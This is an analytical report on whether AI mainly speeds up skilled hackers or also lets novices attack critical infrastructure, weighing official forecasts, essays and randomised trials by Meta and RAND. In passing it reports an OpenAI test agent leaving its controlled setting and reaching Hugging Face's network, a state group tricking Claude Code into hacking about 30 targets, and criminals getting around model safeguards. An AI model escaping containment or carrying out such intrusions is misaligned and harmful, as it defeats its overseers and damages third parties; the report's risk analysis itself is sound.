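# Has AI made skilled hackers more efficient without enabling novices to attack critical infrastructure?

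## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are programs that produce text, including computer code, in response to written instructions. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and within weeks security researchers were asking what such programs would do for hackers. A common answer since then is that AI makes experienced hackers faster and more productive but does not enable beginners to attack critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the systems that daily life depends on, such as power, water, transport and health care.

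NBC News' *Criminals, good guys and foreign spies* (August 2025) makes both parts of the claim. It reported that language models had become adept at "translating plain language into computer code" and were "making skilled hackers better and faster". But the technology had not turned complete novices into experts or let would-be cyberterrorists shut down the electric grid, according to the article.

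The NBC sentence rules out less than the common claim does. Someone far from expert can still change a setting on a badly protected water pump, and an attack on infrastructure can be much smaller than a national blackout. If AI let a beginner tamper with one town's pump, the NBC sentence would still be true, but the common claim would be false. A counterexample to the common claim must involve an unskilled person who successfully attacks critical infrastructure and would have failed without AI. State hackers who use AI against a water utility don't qualify because they were already skilled, and a teenager who uses it to break into a shop's website doesn't qualify because the shop isn't critical infrastructure.

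### Efficiency and capability

Researchers use *uplift* to mean the difference between what a person achieves with access to AI and what the same person, or a similar one, achieves without it. Efficiency uplift means doing a task one could already do, but faster, more cheaply or more often. For example, a bookkeeper who has always written her own spreadsheet formulas might use AI to close the monthly accounts in two hours instead of five. Capability uplift means succeeding at something one could not do before, as when a shopkeeper who has never programmed asks AI for a program to track his stock and gets one that works.

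*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), makes a similar distinction between "capability uplift" and "throughput uplift", meaning greater scale and speed. Its definition of capability uplift is somewhat broader than the one used here because it also includes improvements to skills people already have.

If a group of testers completes a task 90 percent of the time with or without AI, but needs four hours with it and ten without, the whole gain is in efficiency. If a group's success rate rises from 2 percent to 40 percent with AI, the gain is mostly in capability. Many real results fall in between, and they depend on the time limit. A beginner might manage the task unaided after two years of study, but a one-day experiment would count that person as unable to do it. Results also depend on what the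 people without AI may use. Anyone with a search engine and free hacking tools can already do more, so AI has less to add.

### Who made the claim, and who disputes it

Doubts about whether AI would help novices came first. In early 2023, CyberScoop's *Reality check* included an interview with Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 and had earlier written malware himself. Despite a decade of experience with malware, he needed three hours to get one functional piece of code out of ChatGPT. "Someone with no programming experience won't even know what prompts to give it," he said. Drew Lohn of Georgetown University was more concerned, because an intrusion may not require new malware and a chatbot could walk more people through existing tools.

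Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), made the part of the claim about skilled hackers in April 2023, in a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, he predicted that AI would "optimize the workflow". He expected hackers who used it to outperform those who did not, but he did not expect it to replace hackers in the near term.

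His better-known remarks, made in January 2024 at a conference at Fordham University in New York, fit the claim less well. According to Cohen's (2024) Reuters report, *AI advances risk facilitating cyber crime, top US officials say*, Joyce said that less capable people were using AI to guide hacking operations they could not otherwise have carried out, which is capability uplift. The university's own account, Fordham Now's *Hackers use AI to improve English says NSA official*, quotes him directly as saying that AI serves "to make them better at the technical aspect of a hack", which could describe only an improvement in existing skills. The two accounts of the talk therefore differ on the point at issue. Neither has Joyce connecting these less capable people with attacks on utilities, and "less capable" may well mean working criminals of moderate skill rather than novices.

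Other officials went further. James Smith, who ran the FBI's New York office, told the same conference that the bureau was already seeing more intrusions because AI had lowered the technical barriers. Axios' *AI makes it easier for anyone to become a cybercriminal* (2024) took its headline from a point that Jen Easterly, head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made in May 2024. Among these early statements, the claim that AI has made skilled hackers more efficient has support from officials, but the claim that it has not enabled novices has support only from practitioners and journalists.

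Support for the claim was strongest in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of their 50 hacking challenges. They concluded that AI was helping attackers work faster and at larger scale rather than enabling disruptive change. Tom's Hardware's *Report claims 'the era of AI hacking has arrived'* covered the NBC article and called AI a force multiplier. In November, Breaking Defense (2025) wrote that AI was not replacing human hackers "yet".

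People disagree partly because they have different targets in mind, so both sides can be right. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security argues that novices gain more noticeably than experienced criminals because they start from nothing. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology says in the same article that attacks on industrial control systems demand deep knowledge of the particular target, which AI tools alone may lack.

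In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published in July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejected outright the claim that AI has not enabled novices to attack critical infrastructure. He argues that computers have been separating ability from skill for decades and that AI is now doing so much faster, because models can break into networks, steal data and destroy systems with little detailed direction. He also expects developers' safeguards to fail in the long run, because people can download models freely and run them on their own machines, where no company can monitor them. The essay presents no measurements, but experiments can test its central premise.

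Joyce's emphasis has also shifted. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing left its controlled setting and got into parts of the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Joyce called this a "watershed moment". Dave Luber, another former NSA cybersecurity director, warned that ransomware groups could gain more access to attacks on previously unknown software flaws, which were once largely limited to states. His warning concerns a shift among people who already know how to hack, since ransomware groups are not novices.

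### From a request to a working program

A language model learns from a large body of text and code to predict what comes next. When someone asks for a program that renames holiday photos by date, the model predicts a likely next fragment of text, adds it, and repeats until the program is complete. The result is often right because the training text contains many plain-English descriptions next to the code that carries them out. But this process does not run the program, so a wrong folder name or two steps in the wrong order are discovered only when someone tries it.

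With a chatbot, the user has to copy the code, run it, read the error message, work out what went wrong and ask again. ChatGPT gave Hutchins usable components, but it muddled the order of operations and generally failed when he tried to combine the parts. He filled the gaps with his own expertise, which a beginner would not have had.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, including any error messages, and the model proposes the next action. An agent asked to rename the holiday photos would run its program on a copy of the folder, find that it fails on pictures without a date, then rewrite and rerun it until every file has a new name. The user would see only the finished folder. The agent now does much of the correcting that used to take expertise, at least where failure is easy to detect,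 as it is when a program returns an error message. It is harder for software to detect whether a guard has noticed an intruder or whether a distant machine has physically carried out a command.

Arguments from 2023 about what chatbot users must know need fresh evidence before they can be applied to agents. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent, Claude Code, into hacking roughly 30 government and industry targets. Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), a page on Joyce's own website, describes how the group divided a full attack into separate steps and had agents carry out all of them. By October 2026, Forlini was describing hackers as "AI agent babysitters" in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026). The Chinese case is evidence that agents can do much of the work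 in an attack, but it doesn't show how much skill is needed to direct them, because the people in charge were professionals.

### The stages of an attack and the people who attempt it

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, a series of stages that attackers must complete to reach their goal. The version that Rodriguez and colleagues use, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. Attackers study the target, prepare their tools, deliver them, exploit a weakness to get in, establish a lasting foothold, control it remotely, and carry out their goal. Hamin and Scott (2024), in *Hacking with AI*, likewise went through an attack phase by phase to see where generative AI might help.

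The chain matters because help with one stage may make little difference if another stage stops the attacker. Imagine a beginner with a 90 percent chance of passing each of six stages and a 5 percent chance at the seventh. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all seven is about 2.7 percent. An AI that made the six easy stages certain would raise this only to 5 percent, while one that raised the hard stage alone to 50 percent would bring it to about 27 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers, and ask whether AI reduces those requirements, which a high score on an isolated exercise does not show.

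Attackers also differ in skill. In this report, a novice is someone with no practical training in hacking. "Script kiddies" run tools that other people wrote, often without understanding them, but they can still do real harm. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Communications of the ACM that the groups Lapsus$ and Killnet are successful examples. Programmers and system administrators may never have attacked anything, but they can read an error message and understand how a network is connected. A skilled attacker can carry out a complete intrusion without AI. Penetration testers, whom owners hire to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them, work at this level, as do criminal groups such as FIN7. State teams have more staff, money and patience. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* groups its forecasts by similar tiers, from less-skilled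 hackers-for-hire to highly capable states.

Writers easily confuse these groups. A study in which programmers improve with AI is weak evidence about people who cannot program, and a criminal the police call "low-skilled" may have years of practice.

### Office computers and industrial equipment

A water company runs two kinds of computer system. Its office IT handles email, bills and customer records. Its operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. OT relies heavily on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run pumps, valves or switches. A break-in on the office side can lose the company data and money without interrupting the water supply. To alter the flow, an intruder normally has to reach the OT and know how to use it. Even an intruder who can send commands that a PLC accepts can do little with them without knowing which pump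 they control and how the rest of the plant will respond.

OT has weaknesses of its own. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, an essay from Idaho National Laboratory, Micah Steffenson writes that operators connected power grids and water systems for efficiency and put off the security trade-offs. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace lists some of the results in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026): equipment exposed to outsiders, fixes that are difficult to install, and systems that nobody can simply switch off. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Axios that attackers once had to buy a specialised device or study its manuals before they could target it. The experts Axios interviewed think AI is reducing that preparation, and the expertise it requires, without changing the basic ways attackers get in. In this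 way, AI might erode the obstacle that Uzun describes.

### What "attack critical infrastructure" can mean

The phrase covers four outcomes of very different difficulty and consequence.

1. **Office entry.** An intruder gets into a utility's ordinary business network. Service continues, though the access may prepare for something worse. In January 2024 Joyce described Chinese state teams working their way into electricity, transport and port organisations so that they could cause disruption at a time of their choosing, according to CyberScoop's *AI is helping US spies catch stealthy Chinese hacking ops*.
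2. **Controller access.** An intruder reaches a PLC or similar device, perhaps one that its owner left open to the internet, and reads or changes something on it. There may be no physical effect. This does not require office entry first.
3. **Local disruption.** A physical process goes wrong at one plant or in one town. In the summer of 2026 hackers affected water pressure in some US towns, and officials there advised residents to boil their water. The Telegraph reported, according to Axios, that a British power plant shut down for four days after a break-in, with no effect on the country's wider supply. The suspects in these cases are Iranian or Iran-backed hackers, not novices.
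4. **Wide or lasting blackout.** Power fails well beyond a single site or town, or stays off for days.

The last outcome ranges widely in severity. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an extreme case, an attack that does $100 billion of damage. Its analysts estimate that this would require cutting power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. Attackers seem to be limited by the organisation needed to apply many different abilities to dozens or hundreds of targets, and the analysts found no single narrow technical obstacle. An attack that does $10 billion of damage seemed markedly easier to them.

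## Arguments and official forecasts about who gains from AI

Much of the debate over who gains from AI is based on reasoning about how hacking works, and government agencies have based forecasts on similar reasoning. The earliest detailed forecast dates from January 2024, so parts of it can be checked against later events.

### Why experts or novices might gain more

Some people expect experts to gain more because AI output is unreliable and someone has to direct and check it. A skilled attacker knows what to ask for, can divide a large job into pieces that a model handles well, and notices wrong answers. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) notes that during the Chinese state campaign of 2025, Anthropic's AI agents sometimes reported login details that did not exist and "secrets" that were already public. A professional would discard such a report after a quick check,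 but a beginner might waste a day on it or stop because the job seemed finished.

Agents weaken this argument because they can correct mistakes that show up at once, such as an invented password. But recognising that a stolen document is worthless takes judgement, since no error message appears. Experts should therefore keep more of their advantage in tasks that need such judgement.

Some people expect novices to gain more from AI because they have more room to improve. A professional who already completes nine out of ten tasks can gain only one more, while a beginner who completes none could gain all ten. But these figures are upper limits. A beginner who goes from zero tasks to two has improved more than the professional could, and may still be unable to finish an attack.

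Schneier argues that software separates ability from skill, which is a different reason to worry about novices. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier considers the claim partly bravado, but causing such damage did require skill at the time. Then prewritten tools spread, and script kiddies could run them without that skill. On this view, the number of possible attackers depends on how widely the tools circulate, and AI is a tool that needs even less instruction. Schneier accepts that skilled people still get better results from models.

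He also worries that new attackers who get their ability from AI will have skipped the long training that teaches professionals a code of conduct along with their skills. He credits that training for the fact that few doctors poison people and few bridge engineers destroy bridges, though they know how. He doesn't think developers can simply remove the dangerous knowledge from their models, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to attack.

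Two readers raised useful objections beneath the essay. One pointed out that libraries already hold good advice on poisons, but most people cannot understand it well enough to use it. This objection is strong against worries about chatbots, but weaker when an AI agent carries out the steps itself. The other argued that the number of unskilled attackers hardly matters, because a defence that stops one of them will stop them all. That would be true if they all attacked the same well-defended system in the same way, but with thousands of unevenly protected targets, more attackers make it more likely that someone finds a weak one. Schneier's history shows that tools can let more people carry out attacks, but he names no case of an unskilled person using AI to attack a utility.

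### Success rates and working hours

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has five independent stages and a novice has a probability of 0.5 of passing each one. The novice then completes 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, of attempts. If AI raises the probability to 0.9 for two of the stages, the success rate becomes 0.9² × 0.5³, or about 10 percent.

Now suppose one stage is much harder and the novice passes it only one time in a hundred. Without AI, the novice succeeds in 0.5⁴ × 0.01 of attempts, or about one in 1,600. If AI raises the pass rate for the four easier stages from 0.5 to 0.9, the novice succeeds in 0.9⁴ × 0.01 of attempts, or about one in 150. That is about ten times as often, but the novice still fails more than 99 percent of the time. Gains in the early stages, such as those in a trial by the research organisation RAND, therefore do not by themselves show that people can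 finish an attack.

A success rate of one in 150 is useless against a chosen target but less so for an attacker who will accept any victim. Over 150 independent attempts at different targets, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 percent with AI, compared with 9 percent without it. These figures hold only if the hard stage depends on luck, such as whether a particular owner has left a device unprotected. A novice who fails because they don't understand the equipment will probably fail at every site.

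AI mainly saves time for a skilled attacker who already passes nearly every stage. If each of the five stages takes 8 hours and AI halves four of them, an attack takes 24 hours instead of 40, so the attacker can finish five attacks in 120 hours instead of three. The remaining stage limits this gain too, because even if AI cut the other four to nothing, each attack would still take 8 hours.

Whether novices or experts gain more therefore depends on the measure. The novice had the larger proportional gain, with a tenfold rise in success rate compared with a two-thirds rise in the expert's output, but only the expert completes two extra attacks.

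### Efficiency and effectiveness

Lennart Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that even large gains in speed may matter little. In his essay for the website Lawfare, he accepts that AI makes attackers more efficient, especially those with few resources, but argues that this doesn't necessarily make them more effective. He defines effectiveness as the ability to break into systems reliably, make them do what the attacker wants and avoid detection, in a way that serves the attacker's goals.

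Maschmeyer thinks current models are much better at detection, which defenders depend on, than at deception, which attackers depend on. He also says that models tend to reproduce patterns from their training data, whereas the best hacking groups stand out for originality. He adds that models behave unpredictably and invent facts, which makes operations that can already fail in many ways riskier. He expects these problems to grow as an attacker moves from finding a weakness to exploiting it, controlling the system and producing an effect. He suggests that automation may even make the most advanced groups less effective.

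Maschmeyer uses the Chinese campaign as one of his main examples. AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the campaign succeeded against only a small number of its roughly 30 targets. The attackers relied almost entirely on known, publicly available tools, which well-equipped defenders can detect. Maschmeyer concludes that the same approach would probably have failed against a single chosen target.

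He also discusses a small group of hacktivists, people who hack for political causes, who used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They guided the models through more than 1,000 prompts, so they could work only as fast as they could type and read. A month earlier, another group had taken more than 15 times as much data from the same government by traditional methods.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look because neither has a proper comparison. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the Chinese group would have breached without AI, so a high failure rate doesn't show that AI made it less effective. The larger theft in Mexico shows that hackers could steal more without AI, but different people carried it out, so it doesn't show what the smaller group could have done without AI.

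Maschmeyer's prediction also depends on attackers and defenders both continuing to adopt AI, organisations fixing the weaknesses it finds, and AI development staying on its present course. The second condition looks doubtful, since British officials say that organisations often leave available fixes uninstalled. His view that models lack originality has also become harder to defend. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved its hardest hacking test, a simulated network in which it had planted no flaw. However, the institute ran the test without active defenders, so the result provides little evidence about deception.

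Even if Maschmeyer is right about states, his argument does not support the claim that novices pose no threat to infrastructure. He expects AI to make the most difference at the lower end of the skill range, where attackers can use common tools against "soft" targets that cannot afford advanced defences. A small town's water company could easily be such a target.

### What the UK's cyber agency expected

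The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has made the most detailed official forecasts. In January 2024, its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast how much three types of attacker would gain from AI over the next two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" in the table means more than "moderate uplift".

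| Task | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Manipulating people, phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and code that exploits flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
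| Moving through a network after entry | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

In the forecast, the less-skilled group gains at least as much as either of the other groups in researching targets, manipulating people and copying data out. In malware and exploits it gains more than organised crime but perhaps less than highly capable states. It gains nothing in moving through a network, which matters for infrastructure because intruders usually have to cross the network to get from a utility's office computers to its industrial equipment, unless a controller is exposed to the internet. For intruders who have to cross the network, the forecast resembles the worked example, where four easier stages improve and the hard one does not. The table also has no row for operating industrial equipment once an intruder has reached it.

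The NCSC's text on malware and exploit development is hard to reconcile with its table. The agency wrote that any limited uplift would very probably go only to attackers who were already capable, yet the table gives the least skilled group a moderate gain. Perhaps the analysts had simple or ready-made tools in mind for novices, since they also expected capable groups to sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. The agency's term "capability uplift" also covers gains in efficiency, so the table does not show whether each group would gain new abilities, greater efficiency or both.

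In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that skilled criminals would find ways around the safeguards on commercial models and rent out the resulting tools. Novices would then improve, again from a low base, at opportunistic information gathering and at "disruptive operations", which the 2024 assessment had not included among their gains. The agency judged advanced attacks automated from start to finish unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved.

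Attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and in its 2025 assessment the NCSC expected AI to shorten that time further. It thought this would very probably increase the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly to poorly secured operational technology, but it did not link that threat to novices.

In these documents, words such as "unlikely" stand for fixed ranges of probability. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. One fully automated attack before 2027 would therefore not prove the forecast wrong, since the NCSC gave it about a one-in-three chance.

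### How the forecasts compare with later reports

In 2024 the NCSC mainly predicted that AI would improve existing methods of attack, and its later reports are consistent with this. According to Insurance Times, the agency concluded in its October 2025 annual review that attackers had largely used AI to improve existing techniques rather than create entirely new ones. In the AI chapter of the next review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency emphasises greater speed, scale and efficiency and expects little change in attackers' goals. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen login details or the manipulation of staff.

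The match between the prediction and the outcome deserves only moderate weight, because the same agency made the prediction and judged the outcome, and because nearly any intrusion involves some existing method. If an unskilled person used AI to exploit an old flaw in a water company's system, the attack would fit the prediction but refute the common claim that AI has not enabled novices to attack critical infrastructure.

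The prediction about the number of attacks is harder to score. In January 2024 the NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase the volume of attacks within two years. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials said much the same in early November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

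That rise came about eight months after the two-year forecast period ended. It could have started earlier, but we can't tell because none of these reports compares attack numbers before and after January 2024. In the forecast, the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively, but more criminals or weaker defences could produce the same increases.

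The report of 24 November is the most informative on the question about novices. The NCSC warned that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and cutting their costs. It said this was mainly because software for running AI agents through an attack is widely available, as are cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. This is close to the 2025 forecast that AI tools would spread to more people, although the software was intended for security testers rather than criminals. The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already obtain.

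The comparison with a *typical* attacker supports the claim that AI has mainly brought efficiency, at least for existing attackers. But it doesn't cover novices, and a tool that gives an experienced criminal no new abilities may still let a beginner do something for the first time.

Events have cast more doubt on the forecast about automation. In the Chinese campaign, which Anthropic made public six months after that forecast, professionals still chose the targets and built the system. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Since the forecast concerned advanced attacks, these incidents do not clearly contradict it. But after the AI Security Institute's test result in December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability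 demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risks. The forecast could still be right about attacks by criminals or states, but its premise that skilled people must stay involved looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

The newest forecasts run to 2028. Constantin reports that in its November review the NCSC called it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by then. The agency also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency's head said in June that attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. All of these predictions could come true without any attacks by novices. For example, an experienced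 gang could fulfil the ransomware forecast by locking a hospital's office computers with AI-written malware.

### American and allied assessments

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the US body that advises the government on science, is closer to Schneier's view than to Maschmeyer's. Its experts expect attackers to benefit more than defenders in the near term. They reason that an attacker needs only one weakness, and that AI can speed up finding it, studying the target and deceiving staff. The defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to coordinate people and test that each fix doesn't break something else. The experts also think AI is reducing the expertise and money that sophisticated operations require. Like Schneier, they doubt that restricting access to advanced models will work for long.

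NCSC statements have differed on whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, one of its senior technical officials, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. According to Martin, the November review stated that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they control their own systems, provided that they invest in using it. The two positions are compatible if attackers lead now and defenders can catch up. How long that takes matters especially for novices, who have the best chance against organisations that are slow to improve.

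In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*, which called on leaders to act swiftly because AI was rapidly transforming the risks. The agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", in a passage that Schneier quotes. He found the statement more measured than the headlines about it, and most of its advice was decades old. The statement is good evidence that officials are alarmed about the pace of change, but it is a call to action for executives and does not estimate what novices can do.

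### How much weight expert judgement can bear

Agencies such as the NCSC have classified intelligence and victim reports that outside researchers rarely see, so they are well placed to notice when attackers adopt a new tool or a familiar weakness becomes more dangerous. When agencies, academics and independent writers all conclude that AI speeds up parts of an attack, their agreement is reasonable support for the claim that AI has made skilled hackers more efficient. It is weaker evidence than several separate measurements would be, because many of these experts are interpreting the same few incidents and test results.

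Outsiders cannot check the classified part of the evidence. Warnings meant to make executives act can emphasise danger, as can reports from companies that sell AI or security products. The National Academies experts acknowledge that no widely accepted methods exist for measuring AI's cyber capabilities, which are advancing faster than anyone can measure them. Their consultation contains no formal findings or recommendations.

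Incident counts cannot test the claim about novices. The NCSC handled 80 nationally significant incidents in its latest reporting year, but that total does not show how skilled each attacker was or whether the attack would have failed without AI. Experts can make informed guesses about both, but to find out, researchers have to compare similar people with and without AI.

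## Experiments with novices and other non-experts

Meta ran a small experiment of this kind in 2024, using hacking exercises. RAND ran a larger, better-designed trial in 2025 and 2026, which remains the best experiment on how much chatbots help people who are not expert hackers.

### Meta's study of its own employees

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested whether Meta's model Llama 3 405B helped 62 of the company's employees break into practice machines. Half were security experts with hacking experience from their jobs, competitions or professional certificates. The other 31, labelled novices, were beginners at hacking, but to take part they had to know how to use a Linux terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer.

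Each participant attacked one machine for an hour with only a search engine, then a different machine for an hour with the search engine and the model, which they used through a chat window. Each attack had four phases: finding out what the machine was running, spotting a weakness, getting in and taking full control.

The novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases without the model and 39 of 124 with it. This 22 percent increase was not statistically significant, since its p-value was 0.34 and the usual threshold is 0.05. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. No novice took full control of a machine, with or without the model. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with the model, which could also easily be chance.

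Everyone used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice on a similar task, and more participants would not have fixed this flaw. The practice may have made the model look more useful than it was. Some participants were also running late for meetings, which may have made it look less useful. Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in the main text, but in the appendix they accept that the data cannot separate the model's effect from chance or bias.

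Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. But across the whole study, people who rated the model higher improved hardly more than the rest, with correlations below 0.2. Hackers who report that AI has made them more productive could be similarly mistaken.

### How RAND ran its trial

RAND avoided the problem of order by deciding at random who could use AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. About half had access to AI, and the rest formed a control group. Random assignment makes talent, patience and experience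 about equally common in both groups, apart from chance, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the AI.

The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants in the earlier study used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges. In the follow-up, AI agents solved every challenge in under an hour.

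The exercises formed three attack chains, which covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The researchers divided each chain into a series of questions so they could see how far people got even if they did not finish. They reported results separately for novices and for "technical participants", who had technical skills and in some cases a security background but were not expert hackers.

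### What RAND found

Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Across the three chains and both skill levels, AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people finished.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate for novices was 18 percentage points higher with AI. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Taken at face value, the novices' figure means that AI enabled about one in five or six of them to finish a chain they would otherwise not have finished in the time available, which would be a fairly large capability uplift.

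AI also seemed to save time. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The speed ratios are also weak because they include only people who finished. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the finishers may differ. If only the most able novices finish without AI, while AI also helps some slower ones finish, the ratio would understate how much time AI saves a typical novice. If AI instead led the slower novices to give up early, the ratio would overstate the saving.

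As in Meta's study, the estimated effects for novices favour AI but are not statistically significant, and most people failed at the later parts of an attack. However, none of Meta's novices completed an attack, while at least 18 percent of RAND's novices with AI must have finished the easiest chain, given the 18-point gain. Better models may explain some of that difference, but RAND's participants also had far more than the one hour Meta allowed, and the tasks were different. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show how much chatbots improved in between.

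### Why an insignificant result is not proof of no effect

A trial with too few participants can miss a real effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of RAND's participants were novices, 39 in each group, and that 20 percent of them finished the easiest chain without AI and 38 percent with it. The gain would be 18 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about minus 2 to plus 38 points. So AI might have made no difference, or might have nearly tripled the success rate.

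If the true effect were 18 points, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require nearly 100 novices in each group. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to report the size of an effect and its confidence interval instead of relying on whether the result is significant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to make clear which effects an experiment was large enough to detect.

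To show that AI gives novices almost no help, a trial would need a narrow confidence interval close to zero. If about 30 percent of novices finish a chain, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires around 650 novices in each group. RAND's trial had 157 people in total, too few to show that chatbots gave novices no uplift, although its "statistically insignificant" result could easily be misreported that way in headlines.

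The same caution applies to the comparison between novices and technical participants. The estimates lean towards larger gains for novices in both completion and speed, the opposite of what one would expect if AI mainly helped experts. But the estimated gains in completion, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, differ by only 13 points, and that difference carries the uncertainty of both estimates. If the technical participants also numbered 39 in each group and their completion rate rose from 60 to 65 percent, the interval for the difference would run from about minus 16 to plus 42 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

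Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain. A harder chain would normally give them more room, but RAND's were so difficult that almost nobody from either group finished them.

The failures on the harder chains are firmer evidence than the comparisons between groups, because most people who used chatbots failed whether the chatbots raised the success rate from zero to 1 percent or from 1 percent to 3. If, for example, 2 of 78 people with AI completed a hard chain, the 95 percent confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 0.3 to 9 percent. That would rule out the idea that 2025 chatbots let most non-experts carry out such attacks within a day, but a small minority might still succeed, which could matter if many people tried.

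### Help with getting started

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to an "execution" boost that would raise performance on every task. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going.

This counts against Marcus Hutchins's argument that beginners would not know what to ask. RAND's novices seem to have found useful things to ask at the start, when they knew least. However, they had a list of questions to give them some idea of what to look for, which a beginner attacking a real company's network would not have.

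Whether the gain would carry over to criminals depends partly on how much of it came from skill and how much from motivation. A study volunteer may give up after an hour of confusion, and a chatbot can prevent that by suggesting something else to try. A criminal who expects to make money already has a reason to persist, so AI might add less. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that properly rewarding participants can dramatically affect their performance. If AI helped mainly by supplying basic skills, the gain should carry over better to criminals who lack them.

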